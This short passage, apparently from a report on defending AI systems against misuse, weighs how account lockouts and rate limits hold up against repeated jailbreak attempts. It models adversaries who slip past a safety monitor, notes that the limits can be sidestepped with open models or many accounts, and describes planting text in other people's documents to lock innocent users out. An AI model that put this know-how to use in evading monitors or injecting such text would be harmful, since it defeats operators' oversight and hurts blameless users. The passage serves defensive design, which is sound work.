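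Limits on repeated attempts make searching harder. At a success rate of 14.5% per attempt, an adversary with ten independent attempts has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are less independent. If each attempt in Russinovich's experiment had had an independent 30% chance of success, 24 wordings would almost certainly have succeeded on all 18 cases, but they succeeded on only 13.

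If an operator closes an account after three flagged requests, an adversary with e = 0.05 and s = 0.9 averages about 3.2 attempts and 0.5 harmful answers. With e = 0.8, the adversary averages 15 attempts and about 12 harmful answers, because the operator can count only the attempts that the monitor catches. These limits therefore work best against adversaries who are still learning to evade the monitor. They don't stop someone from practising on a private copy of an open model or using many accounts.

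If a system locks users out after a few alarms, an adversary could plant text in other people's documents to trigger those alarms and lock out an innocent user. An operator can prevent this by counting only alarms caused by what the user wrote, and by handling suspicious documents separately.
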